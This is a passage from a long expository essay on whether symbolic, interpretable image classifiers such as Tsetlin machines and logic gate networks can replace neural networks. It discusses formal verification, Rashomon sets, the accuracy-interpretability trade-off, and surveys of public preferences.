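|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in the table | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1.05 million | 16.8 million |
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 81.2% | 84.3% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

A person can read a table of 16 rows but not one of 65,536, although the formula may be much shorter than the table. These networks also begin with an ordinary convolutional layer with decimal weights, so even the version with 16-row tables consists only partly of logic rules. An earlier paper on the method was titled *A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2022). The newer title replaces "Interpretable" with "Compact".

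### Maps, templates and shorter rules

Supporters of Tsetlin machines reply that nobody has to read the clauses one by one, because software can summarise them. Shende and colleagues draw two kinds of map. For a single image, the program finds the clauses that match and vote for the class, places each one where it matched, and multiplies it by its weight. At each pixel, it then adds the literals that require the pixel to be bright and subtracts those that require it to be dark. For a whole class, it does the same with all the clauses that vote for the class. Since a clause can match in many places, the program estimates its position from how often it matched in each place during training, and the researchers call this map approximate.

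These maps can expose real faults, such as the machine that used the face to detect a necktie. However, they leave out clauses that vote against the class, and they don't show which pixels have to occur together. For example, the noisy XOR machine's two clauses in favour are "x1 AND NOT x2" and "NOT x1 AND x2". If both have the same weight, x1 gets +1 from one clause and −1 from the other, and so does x2. The class map would then be blank, and the two inputs that determine the answer would look the same as the ten irrelevant ones. Such a map is therefore an explanation made afterwards, with some of the same weaknesses as a saliency map for a neural network, though it starts from rules that people can inspect.

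The software library by Thambawita and colleagues also draws convolutional clauses as small pictures, so a person can see the stroke that each clause detects. For tables, it puts the names of measurements into the rules, as in "worst_perimeter>=105.9". It can also limit the length of clauses. When a clause over the limit matches an image, the program treats it as if it had not matched, which pushes its literals towards exclusion. Short clauses are easier to read, but the limit does not restrict how many there are. One benchmark for the library allows 20 literals per clause and up to 5,000 clauses per digit, or up to a million literals across the ten digits.

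*Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) extracts rules that reproduce a truth-table network exactly. It shortens the rules using input combinations whose output doesn't matter, then prunes the list by removing rules that correlate with others. Pruning can change some of the model's answers, so anyone who relies on the shorter list has to measure its accuracy again.

The best evidence for defenders of symbolic models is probably Hnilov's smallest fuzzy Tsetlin machine, which scored 92.18% on Fashion-MNIST with only 20 clauses in all. A person could look at every clause, though a clause that scores partial matches is more like a checklist than a rule. Finding out whether people could predict the machine's answers from those checklists would take an experiment like the ones below.

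### What people do with a transparent model

Premise 1 is partly a claim about human behaviour. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested it in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added the results. One version used two features (bathrooms and floor area) and the other used eight. Some participants saw the numbers inside the model and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and practically identical predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

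To see whether people would notice a mistake, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, so its price for this apartment was far too high.

| Experiment | People | Situation | Did people who saw inside the model correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high | yes |
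| 3 | 1,000 | own estimates first | no difference |
| 4 | 800 | no warning about unusual apartments | yes |
| 4 | (same study) | warning | no difference |

Participants who could see the two-feature model's internals were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, and they were worse at spotting the mistake when they weren't warned.

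Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. This fits the fourth experiment, where the disadvantage disappeared when a message in red drew attention to the number of bathrooms. People may also have stuck too closely to their earlier figure. In the first two experiments, they predicted the model's price before giving their own, and those who understood the model started from a price that was too high.

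In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight numbers in the transparent, complex model were the least able to predict its output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. Still, eight numbers are far fewer than 2,500 clauses.

The researchers themselves, however, saw by reading the model that it valued bathrooms too highly. They designed the unusual apartments to exploit this fault, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Premise 1 therefore seems right for someone who studies a small model before anyone uses it, but doubtful for a user who has to judge one case after another. The participants were laypeople and the task was about prices, so radiologists who check a classifier of scans might behave differently. Still, the survey of neural-backed trees,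 in which people followed a readable explanation that was usually wrong, also casts doubt on the premise for users.

Some simple remedies don't require a transparent model. Users could make their own judgement before seeing the model's prediction, and software could flag unusual inputs.

### What a solver can check

A model that no person can follow may still be open to checking by machine. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds true-or-false values that satisfy it or proves that there are none. A Boolean classifier is itself a formula, so a user can have the solver search for a counterexample by joining three conditions:

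(the altered image is within the allowed limits) AND (the circuit turns this image into this answer) AND (the answer is wrong)

If the solver finds a solution, that solution is an altered image that fools the model, and the user can confirm this by running the model on it. If no solution exists, no alteration within the limits fools the model. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced an exact translation of this kind for neural networks with two-valued weights. The same technique can determine whether two networks always give the same answer, so it would be a good way to check a pruned model against the original.

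Benamira and colleagues applied a solver to truth-table networks. They report verified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly whatever the permitted alteration:

| Dataset | Permitted change per pixel (scale of 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 25 | 98.33% | 95.12% | 0.012 seconds |
| MNIST | about 76 | 97.43% | 66.24% | 0.065 seconds |
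| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 49.23% | 32.32% | 0.06 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 31.13% | 21.08% | 0.04 seconds |

The first row is a strong result because the same model is about as accurate as a good MLP and provably stable on 95% of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, the accurate model and the checkable models are again different. The verified models get at least half the photographs wrong, and the truth-table network that scores 84.63% has 1.2 billion gates and is not in the table of verified models.

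Such checks also work on ordinary neural networks, but take longer. In a comparison on seven standard benchmarks, a leading verifier needed an average of 96 seconds per MNIST image and 175 per CIFAR-10 image, and ran out of time on 13% and 27% of them, respectively. Checks of the truth-table networks took 0.06 and 0.14 seconds and always finished. Benamira and colleagues warn that this isn't a direct comparison, since their networks were designed to be easy to check. Boolean models also avoid rounding, which can invalidate a proof about a network with decimal weights.

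Verifiers can also contain bugs. For *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed a test in which the correct verdicts are known in advance, so any wrong verdict reveals a bug. The test converts 100 random logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into neural networks with one hidden layer.

### Which properties people can state formally

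A solver can only check a property that someone has written as a formula. Robustness around a single image is easy to write down, such as "if no pixel changes by more than 2, the answer stays the same", and checking it belongs to the class of problems that SAT solvers handle. Measuring the robustness of a whole model can require counting over all possible inputs, and *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) places this in a harder class than that. It converts networks into circuits that make the counting easier, and tries the method on handwritten digits.

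A demand that all similar inputs get the same answer would be too strict. It is possible to turn a picture of a three into an eight by changing one pixel at a time, and somewhere along the way the answer has to change. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, therefore apply the demand only to confident answers. For all pairs of inputs x and x′:

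if x and x′ are similar, and conf(f(x)) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′)

Here f(x) is the predicted class, and conf is the winning class's share of all the 1s in the last layer. If the last layer outputs 40 ones and 30 belong to the winning class, the confidence is 0.75. The solver receives two copies of the circuit and searches for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule. The researchers repeat the search with different values of κ and find a confidence level above which no such pair exists.

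They used this to test fairness on tables of personal data, including a COMPAS dataset. Here, "similar" means that two people are alike in everything except, say, ethnicity. In one small credit model, changing only a person's age never altered the answer. Such a proof covers every possible applicant, which no test set could do. But it can't rule out indirect discrimination, because a model may ignore ethnicity and still rely on inputs that correlate with it.

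The circuits in this study had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, so the largest had about 900. The best CIFAR-10 network has some 68,000 times as many gates. Even among these small circuits, the solver did not finish within eight hours for models with more than 100 gates per layer on German Credit, the dataset with the most features.

For images, the fairness test fails for a more basic reason. In a table, the solver can change the entry for ethnicity and keep the others fixed, but a photograph of a face has no such entry, and no formula over pixels describes the same person with a different ethnicity. Similarly, nobody can write down "every photograph of a frog gets the label 'frog'", because that would take a definition of a frog in terms of pixels, which people could already use as the classifier.

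## Whether interpretability must cost accuracy

The symbolic models that classify photographs well are too large to read, but a smaller model of equal accuracy might exist. On many tables of noisy measurements, short models are about as accurate as complex ones, and there is a mathematical argument for why. But that argument gives little reason to expect a short model to classify CIFAR-10 images accurately when it works directly on pixels.

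### Breiman's dilemma

The statistician Leo Breiman co-invented CART, a widely used method for growing decision trees, and later invented random forests. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) argued that simplicity and accuracy conflict because accuracy "generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called this the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better.

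His evidence came mainly from comparing single CART trees with forests on ten datasets. These are the test errors for five of them:

| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten ZIP code digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Glass fragments | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

A neural network designed for the ZIP code digits had an error rate of 5.1%. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

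The diabetes data fit his claim poorly. A single tree and a forest of 50 or 100 trees both got about a quarter of the cases wrong, and the forest was only 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

### Rudin's reply

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that for many problems of this kind there is no conflict, partly because Breiman judged all decision trees by CART. CART chooses each question by what separates the classes best at that point and never optimises the tree as a whole, so a better tree of the same size may exist. Finding the best small tree is computationally hard and was out of reach in 1984, but newer algorithms can often find a very good one in seconds or minutes.

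*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the credit-scoring company FICO, in which models use 23 facts about a person's credit history to predict whether the person will default on a loan. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time and boosted trees 72.3%. A single tree with seven leaves, which took 8.1 seconds to find, scored about 72%. The best score, 73.8%, came from a model that the researchers consider interpretable.

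Credit scorers had noticed this long before. Bruce Hoadley of the same company, then named Fair Isaac, wrote in a published comment on Breiman's paper that a simple scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman regarded this as an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm. Rudin also points out that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as well as the COMPAS court score does.

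Interpretable models are sometimes less accurate even on tabular data, so it is safer to say that the loss is often small than that there is none. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, where random forests beat the main transparent method by less than five points on average. Newer algorithms might narrow that gap.

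### Many nearly equal models

Rudin's explanation starts from another of Breiman's observations. A researcher who wants to predict an outcome from five of 30 available variables can choose the five in about 140,000 ways. Many of the resulting models usually have almost the same error but differ in which variables matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same crime differently. He also found that removing 2 or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with nearly the same test error.

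Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the observation into a definition. The Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is a class of models, such as all decision trees of depth seven, L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is a tolerance. For example, if the loss is the error rate, the best model's error is 10%, and θ is 5 percentage points, then the Rashomon set contains every model in the class with an error of at most 15%. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class.

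### From a large set to a simple model

If good models are common, some of the simple ones are probably good. Suppose that a share r of a very large class belongs to the Rashomon set, and that n simple models lie scattered through the class as if someone had picked them at random. Then

P(at least one simple model is good) ≈ 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With 500 simple models, this probability is 99.3% if r is 1%, but only 4.9% if r is 0.01%.

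Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that random picking is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models that way. Another of their theorems replaces it with two conditions:

- Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ of it.
- The loss changes smoothly, so that two models a distance D apart differ in loss by at most K × D, for some constant K.

A simple model near a good complex one then has a loss at most K × δ higher. If B separate balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each contains a different simple model, so at least B simple models are good. A larger set fits more balls, which raises this minimum.

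The first condition does most of the work, and it is very demanding for images. One result that Semenova and colleagues cite concerns approximating a smooth function of d inputs with N constant pieces, much as a tree with N leaves would. The error is at most

C × N^(−1/d)

where C depends on the function. Halving this limit takes 2^d times as many pieces. That is 8 times as many for three inputs and about 8 million times as many for the 23 inputs of the credit data. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the factor has 925 digits. Real data can be far easier than this worst case, as the seven-leaf tree shows. But the theorem can't tell anyone in advance that pixels will be easy too.

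Noise makes large Rashomon sets common, according to Rudin and colleagues' 2024 paper. If outcomes are partly random, a model's loss varies more from one sample to the next, and complex models overfit. A careful researcher notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class is close to the best, so by the argument about balls, even simpler models should also perform well.

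### What similar scores reveal

Measuring a Rashomon set directly is slow, so Semenova and colleagues looked for a faster method. They trained logistic regression models, CART trees, random forests, boosted trees and SVMs on 38 public datasets. Separately, they estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data and counting those within 5 points of the best result. Even the "large" ratios were around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent, because nearly all possible trees predict poorly. Small ratios were 10⁻⁴⁰ percent or less.

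Whenever the ratio was large, the five methods scored within about five points of each other. This suggests that if very different algorithms do about equally well, a search for a simple model is worth the effort. This rule of thumb isn't reliable, since similar scores sometimes occurred with small ratios too. A wide spread in scores is therefore better evidence against a large ratio than a narrow spread is for one.

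Applying this rule to the three image datasets is an inference, and an uncertain one. Semenova and colleagues warn that trees of depth seven may be a poor stand-in for other models on images. These are scores from the earlier comparisons:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.18% | 84.42% | 43.03% |
| XGBoost | 97.74% | 90.81% | 55.41% |
| Algebraic, with readout | 98.43% | 89.47% | 53.60% |
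| Best of 360 MLPs | 98.46% | 89.52% | 54.58% |
| Best ordinary network | 99.56% | 92.5% | 97.62% |
| Spread | 5.4 points | 8.1 points | 54.6 points |

On MNIST, very different methods do about equally well, so a fairly simple and accurate model plausibly exists. The FOIL rule lists, with 94.3% accuracy, may already be an example, if up to 1,000 rules count as simple. A tolerance of five points is generous here, though, because the best network misclassifies fewer than 0.5% of the images. Someone who needed 99% accuracy would have to use a much smaller θ, which would shrink the set.

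The spread on CIFAR-10 is ten times as wide, which gives much less reason to expect that a simple, accurate model over raw pixels exists. However, the convolutional network causes most of this spread. XGBoost, the algebraic model and the MLP score within two points of each other, despite having little in common. The Rashomon set may therefore be large among models without built-in assumptions about images, and it could include a simpler model, though that model would also get almost half the photographs wrong.

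### Noisy tables and clear photographs

Rudin limits the claim in much the same way. In a noisy problem, the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, one of two people with identical credit histories may repay a loan while the other doesn't. Rudin calls computer vision "non-noisy" because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. According to the 2025 paper, complex neural networks dominate in vision and language but have made little difference on many noisy problems.

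Rudin and colleagues write that Rashomon sets can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the labels without noise. CIFAR-10 fits this description. A network classifies 97.62% of its test images correctly, so almost all of the labels can be predicted from the images. MNIST isn't noisy either, they write, but almost any method works on it because its classes are far apart. Success on MNIST therefore has a different cause from success on credit data, and there is no reason to assume that this cause applies to photographs.

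Rudin's group also changes what "interpretable" means for images. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that nobody would find an image classifier interpretable just because it used only a few pixels. They recommend neural networks that compare an image with known cases or represent different concepts separately, and say that such networks lose no accuracy. Prototype networks are an example, but they are at best partly interpretable because their encoders remain opaque.

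The 2021 survey also acknowledges that there is "almost always a tradeoff of accuracy with sparsity", particularly for very small models. Most of the symbolic learners in these comparisons depend on sparsity for their interpretability, because a list of pixel rules is readable only if it is short. Rudin's denial of a general trade-off is therefore not enough to support premises 2 and 3 of the substitution argument for these learners.

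### Interpretability as a constraint

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid the dispute over definitions by treating interpretability as a restriction on which models a learner may choose. If H is the set of all available models and H_I is the subset that people judge interpretable, then

lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

The best model in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so a restriction can never lower the best achievable error. But a learner with limited data rarely finds the best model. Its actual error has two parts:

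error = lowest error in the class + extra error from limited data

The second part tends to be smaller for a smaller class. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Lowest error | Extra error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, few examples | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Interpretable models, few examples | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| All models, many examples | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Interpretable models, many examples | 5% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

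The restriction improves accuracy when there are few training examples but lowers it when there are many. The algebraic method's results fit this pattern, since it was more accurate than MLPs with 1,000 training images but not with 50,000. They don't confirm the pattern, because algebraic models aren't a subset of those MLPs.

Restricting a model can improve its accuracy even with 50,000 training images. A convolutional network is an MLP in which many weights must be zero and others must be equal, so it cannot represent most of what an MLP of the same size could. It is still far more accurate on photographs, because the restriction reflects the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Restrictions that make a model readable improve accuracy only if they also happen to suit the data.

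Readable models can also be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of formulas with the form

A₁ OR A₂ OR A₃

where each A joins true-or-false inputs or their negations with AND. Such a formula is short enough to read. But under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always learn one from examples, even when a perfect one exists. Learning becomes efficient if the algorithm may write its answer as a long AND of three-part ORs instead. For the 784 black-and-white pixels of an MNIST image, there are 1,568³, or almost 4 billion, such ORs to consider. The long formula may give the same answers as the short one, but nobody could read it. An algebraic model under the strict subset test is also an AND of many ORs, so its size doesn't prove that the pattern it has learned is complicated.

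Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that accuracy and interpretability conflict only if none of the accurate models is interpretable. Breiman and Rudin can therefore each be right about different datasets. Grote and Buchholz add in *Shaking up the dogma* that a genuine trade-off requires a hard choice, where each option is better in some respect and neither is clearly better overall. A readable tree that misclassifies 70% of CIFAR-10 would not meet that condition, because its readability would not make up for so many errors.

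### A limit of principle or too little research

A symbolic model can in principle match a CNN. A computer runs a neural network on logic gates, so some circuit of gates gives exactly the same answers. How small such a model can be is an open question. Nobody has found a short formula over pixels that classifies CIFAR-10 well, or proved that none exists.

Rudin's 2018 paper gives reasons to attribute the accuracy gap to a lack of research. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. She also says that researchers learn deep learning but not interpretable methods, and that belief in the trade-off discourages many from trying to build interpretable models. Recent progress partly supports this explanation, since logic gate networks and Tsetlin machines each gained more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 within four years.

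However, these gains came largely from more parts and hand-designed image features, which did not make the models readable. Increases in model size are also producing smaller gains.

Tests on fixed datasets may also miss a benefit of readable models. Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some more than a century old. Different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on any fixed version of the data. The larger gains came when engineers could read the models and point out mistakes in the records. It is harder to see how this would work with pixel rules, because even an expert on frogs can't judge whether pixel 350 should be dark.

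Hnilov's fuzzy Tsetlin machine did better on Fashion-MNIST with two clauses per class than the 2019 convolutional machine did with 8,000. This is the best sign that more research could help. Much of the older machine's size was therefore unnecessary, although the newer one used edge detectors. Testing a 20-clause machine on CIFAR-10 would reveal more about how much accuracy a model must lose to be interpretable than setting another record with millions of clauses.

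## How much accuracy a checkable model is worth

A less accurate model can still be the better choice if people can check it and the faults they find would have done more harm than its extra errors. Researchers have asked the public how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, and the answers vary widely with the task and the wording of the question. These answers don't show which model is safer, because that depends on how often an opaque model has a hidden fault and how likely a reader is to find it. Under the illustrative assumptions below, checkability justifies losing 1 percentage point of accuracy but not 13.

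### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether it works well enough to deserve that reliance. People can trust a model that is often wrong, or refuse to use one that is nearly always right. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) cites an argument by Busuioc and Maggetti that governments should aim for calibrated trust in AI rather than simply try to maximise it. Calibrated trust depends on how trustworthy a system has proved to be.

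Attitudes to AI also depend on who is asked, which has no effect on a model's errors. Flanders and Nungsari analysed 40,960 survey responses from 24 national samples and found that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of whether people considered AI good for humanity. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) reports that 79.7% of patients who called themselves AI experts had a positive view of health care facilities that use AI in diagnosis, compared with 46.2% of patients who knew nothing about AI.

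### What people say they would give up

Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, built a system that offers two predictions for the same case, one from a black box and one from a short rule that users can read. To find out when people would choose the rule, they surveyed 154 people, mostly students of computer science and business, and discarded ten who failed the validation questions. In one question, participants played a judge deciding on a sentence. A rule with two conditions predicted that the person would not re-offend, with an estimated accuracy of 66.2%. The black box was 69.3% accurate and gave no explanation.

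Pan and colleagues report that 80% of participants tolerated a loss of up to 4%. This does not mean four percentage points, because they define the loss as a share of the black box's accuracy:

relative loss = (black box's accuracy − rule's accuracy) / black box's accuracy

In the judge's question, the gap of 3.1 points is a relative loss of 3.1 / 69.3, or 4.5%. The same relative loss means something very different for an accurate classifier:

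| Black box's accuracy | Accuracy after a 4% loss | Gap | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.3% (judge's question) | 66.5% | 2.8 points | 9% |
| 97.62% (WideResNet on CIFAR-10) | 93.7% | 3.9 points | 164% |

People who accept slightly more errors from a predictor that is already wrong almost a third of the time may not accept more than twice as many errors from an accurate one. Participants also chose for one case at a time and could go back to the black box for the next, whereas substitution would mean using a symbolic learner for every case.

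The 4% figure is also only a rough threshold. At a loss of 5%, about another 20% of participants switched to the black box. But only 18 questions covered the range from a 25% loss to a 5% gain, so this sudden shift may reflect the particular rules in a few questions. At least 30% of participants still chose the rule at a loss of 25%, which would reduce an accuracy of 69.3% to 52%.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked a similar question about images. They ran 19 studies of 50 people each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each study tested one of four methods. Grad-CAM draws a heatmap for an ordinary CNN that has already been trained, BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare regions with learned prototypes. After working with the explanations, participants stated how accurate a model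 without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it.

| Risk | Example | Extra accuracy required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | recognising bird species for science or education | 6.2 points |
| Medium | recognising products at an automatic checkout | 8.2 points |
| High | interpreting the scene around a self-driving car | 10.9 points |

Taken literally, the result means that participants would accept a self-driving system that was almost 11 points less accurate if it came with explanations of its decisions. The gap between the best logic gate network and the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 is similar, at 11.3 points. But the gate network provides no explanation that a person could follow, so the participants' tolerance for lower accuracy would not extend to it.

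*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found that people favoured accuracy when they had to trade it against explainability, and more strongly when the stakes were high. Two studies tested this with a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". One study had 112 online participants, and the other had 1,344 people from a sample designed to represent the US population. When there was no trade-off, participants considered explanations more important if a decision had serious consequences or allocated something scarce, such as a limited supply of vaccines. The paper's seven studies included 2,475 people in the US and UK.

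The preference was clear but modest. The average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint in both studies, and high stakes moved it by only 0.06 standard deviations in the larger one. The slider also doesn't measure how many points of accuracy people would give up, since no one has a use for a model that is never right. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer "mistakes" may have made it more attractive. They add that they measured attitudes, and that people might behave differently when choosing a real system.

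The results may differ from HIVE's partly because the two studies asked different questions. Kim and colleagues let people use explanations and then asked how much accuracy they would give up to have them, while Nussberger and colleagues asked people to weigh accuracy against interpretability in the abstract.

Even people who have spent days considering the trade-off between accuracy and explanation judge it differently depending on the task. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each made up of 18 members of the public. The jurors spent five days questioning experts and discussing three imaginary systems. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. The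 third was more accurate than the expert but explained almost nothing.

| | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Selecting job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Dealing with offenders | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The jurors' reasons depended on the task. A stroke patient needs a fast, correct diagnosis, and few patients ask how the doctor reached it. A rejected applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors doubted that any job had a single best candidate anyway. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted decisions that an offender could understand and challenge.

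The speakers may have influenced this contrast. In the medical cases, the juries heard from people close to patients, including someone waiting for a kidney. In the other cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts instead of applicants or offenders.

Even within medicine, the results depend on how preferences are measured. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) describes a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients compared AI systems with different combinations of features. Explainability accounted for 26.6% of their preferences and accuracy for 20.6%, the reverse of the juries' priorities. In surveys of this kind, the weight of a feature usually depends on how much it varies between the options, so accuracy will seem less important if all the systems are fairly accurate.

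### Why the answers do not show which model is safer

In all these surveys, the organisers told participants how accurate each system was, and participants had no reason to doubt the figure. The safety argument for transparency is about faults that accuracy figures miss. Someone choosing between accuracies of 66.2% and 69.3% can't tell whether the black box will fail badly on a certain group of people, or whether someone reading the rule would notice a similar problem. Pan and colleagues also asked which model participants would prefer to "use and trust", which asks about a choice and an attitude at once.

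The HIVE results show that a preference for explanations is not evidence that people can use them. In one task, Kim and colleagues showed participants a prediction with its explanation and asked whether the prediction was right. Participants believed 54% to 67% of the wrong predictions, depending on the method and dataset.

In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For bird photographs that the model had classified correctly, participants were right 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, Grad-CAM users did no better than guessing, at 26.4%. Yet across the studies, participants wanted 6 to 11 extra points of accuracy before they would give up explanations.

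ProtoTree's similarity scores for image regions and prototypes also barely correlated with participants' ratings (a correlation of 0.06). A person who reads "this wing resembles that wing" may therefore picture a likeness unrelated to the model's calculation.

Kim and colleagues point out that their participants were not experts, and bird specialists might do better. Preferences still matter, because people affected by a decision may have a right to a say in how it is made, and a hospital gains nothing from a system its doctors refuse to use. But a model's safety depends on its faults and errors, and on what people do about them.

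### A simple decision rule

The following rule is an illustration of how to weigh those effects. Prefer the transparent model if

p × d × L > n × e × c

where

- p is the probability that the opaque model has a serious hidden fault
- d is the chance that transparency would reveal such a fault
- L is the loss if nobody finds it
- n is the number of decisions
- e is the transparent model's extra error rate, which is the accuracy gap written as a fraction
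- c is the average cost of an ordinary error

The left side is the expected benefit of checking, and the right side is the cost of the extra errors. As an invented example, suppose a clinic makes 10,000 decisions, an ordinary error costs $1,000, and an undetected fault would cost $2 million. Suppose also that the opaque model has a 20% chance of such a fault, and that a reader of the transparent model would catch it half the time.

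On CIFAR-10, the algebraic model with the readout is 1 percentage point less accurate than the best MLP, and the best logic gate network is about 13 points less accurate than the strongest neural networks.

| | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 13 points |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of checking | 0.2 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Extra errors | 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 | 10,000 × 0.13 = 1,300 |
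| Cost of extra errors | $100,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Better choice | transparent model | opaque model |

With these numbers, the two sides are equal at a gap of 2 points. At 13 points, the transparent model would be better only if a missed fault cost more than $13 million, or if p × d were above 0.65 instead of 0.1.

The example treats L as a fixed sum, but a hidden fault usually does damage every time a certain kind of case comes up. If it affects a share s of the decisions and costs k each time, then L = n × s × k. The number of decisions cancels out, and the rule becomes

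p × d × s × k > e × c

Suppose again that p × d is 0.1, and that the fault affects 5% of decisions. With a gap of 1 point, the transparent model is better if each mistake caused by the fault does more than twice as much harm as an ordinary error. With a gap of 13 points, each would have to do more than 26 times as much harm. This could happen if the fault led to dangerously ill patients being sent home, while ordinary errors only led to a second scan.

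For the symbolic learners in these comparisons, d matters most, and it falls as the model grows. If d is close to zero, as it probably is for a model with millions of gates or clauses, checking has almost no benefit and even a 1-point gap is too large. Making a model smaller raises d but usually also raises e. Neural-backed trees, by contrast, have a gap of only 0.07 points on CIFAR-10. That gap would cost $7,000 in the example, so a 2% chance of finding the fault would be enough to justify them. But a reader sees only the tree, and the fault may lie in the neural features.

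The rule leaves out several things:

- The transparent model may have hidden faults too. A more complete version would compare the losses that remain in both models after checking.
- People can also find faults in opaque models, for example by testing them on data from another hospital. Strictly, d should be the additional chance that comes from transparency.
- Finding a fault is useful only if someone can repair it or stop using the model, and both reading and repair cost money.
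- The accuracy gap on a test set may differ from the gap in use, especially if people review the answers.
- The rule adds up expected costs. It ignores who bears them and whether a person is entitled to an explanation, and gives no extra weight to avoiding a disaster.

Nobody has good estimates of p and d for image classifiers, so the rule can't settle a real case by itself. But it shows what advocates of a less accurate model would need to demonstrate.

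Rudin describes a simpler way to put a price on accuracy, which applies while a computer searches for a model. The program minimises

share of training errors + λ × size of the model

where size might be the number of rules or of leaves in a tree. If λ is 0.01, the program accepts one more percentage point of training error to remove one rule. This makes the trade explicit, but it puts a price on length instead of safety. Removing one rule from a list of five may help a reader a great deal, whereas removing one clause from a million makes no difference.

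### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

Philosophers have argued about this trade-off most directly in medicine. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a "Validation View" that a sufficiently accurate and reliable tool has little need for explanations, and an "Explanation View" that explanations are important in their own right.

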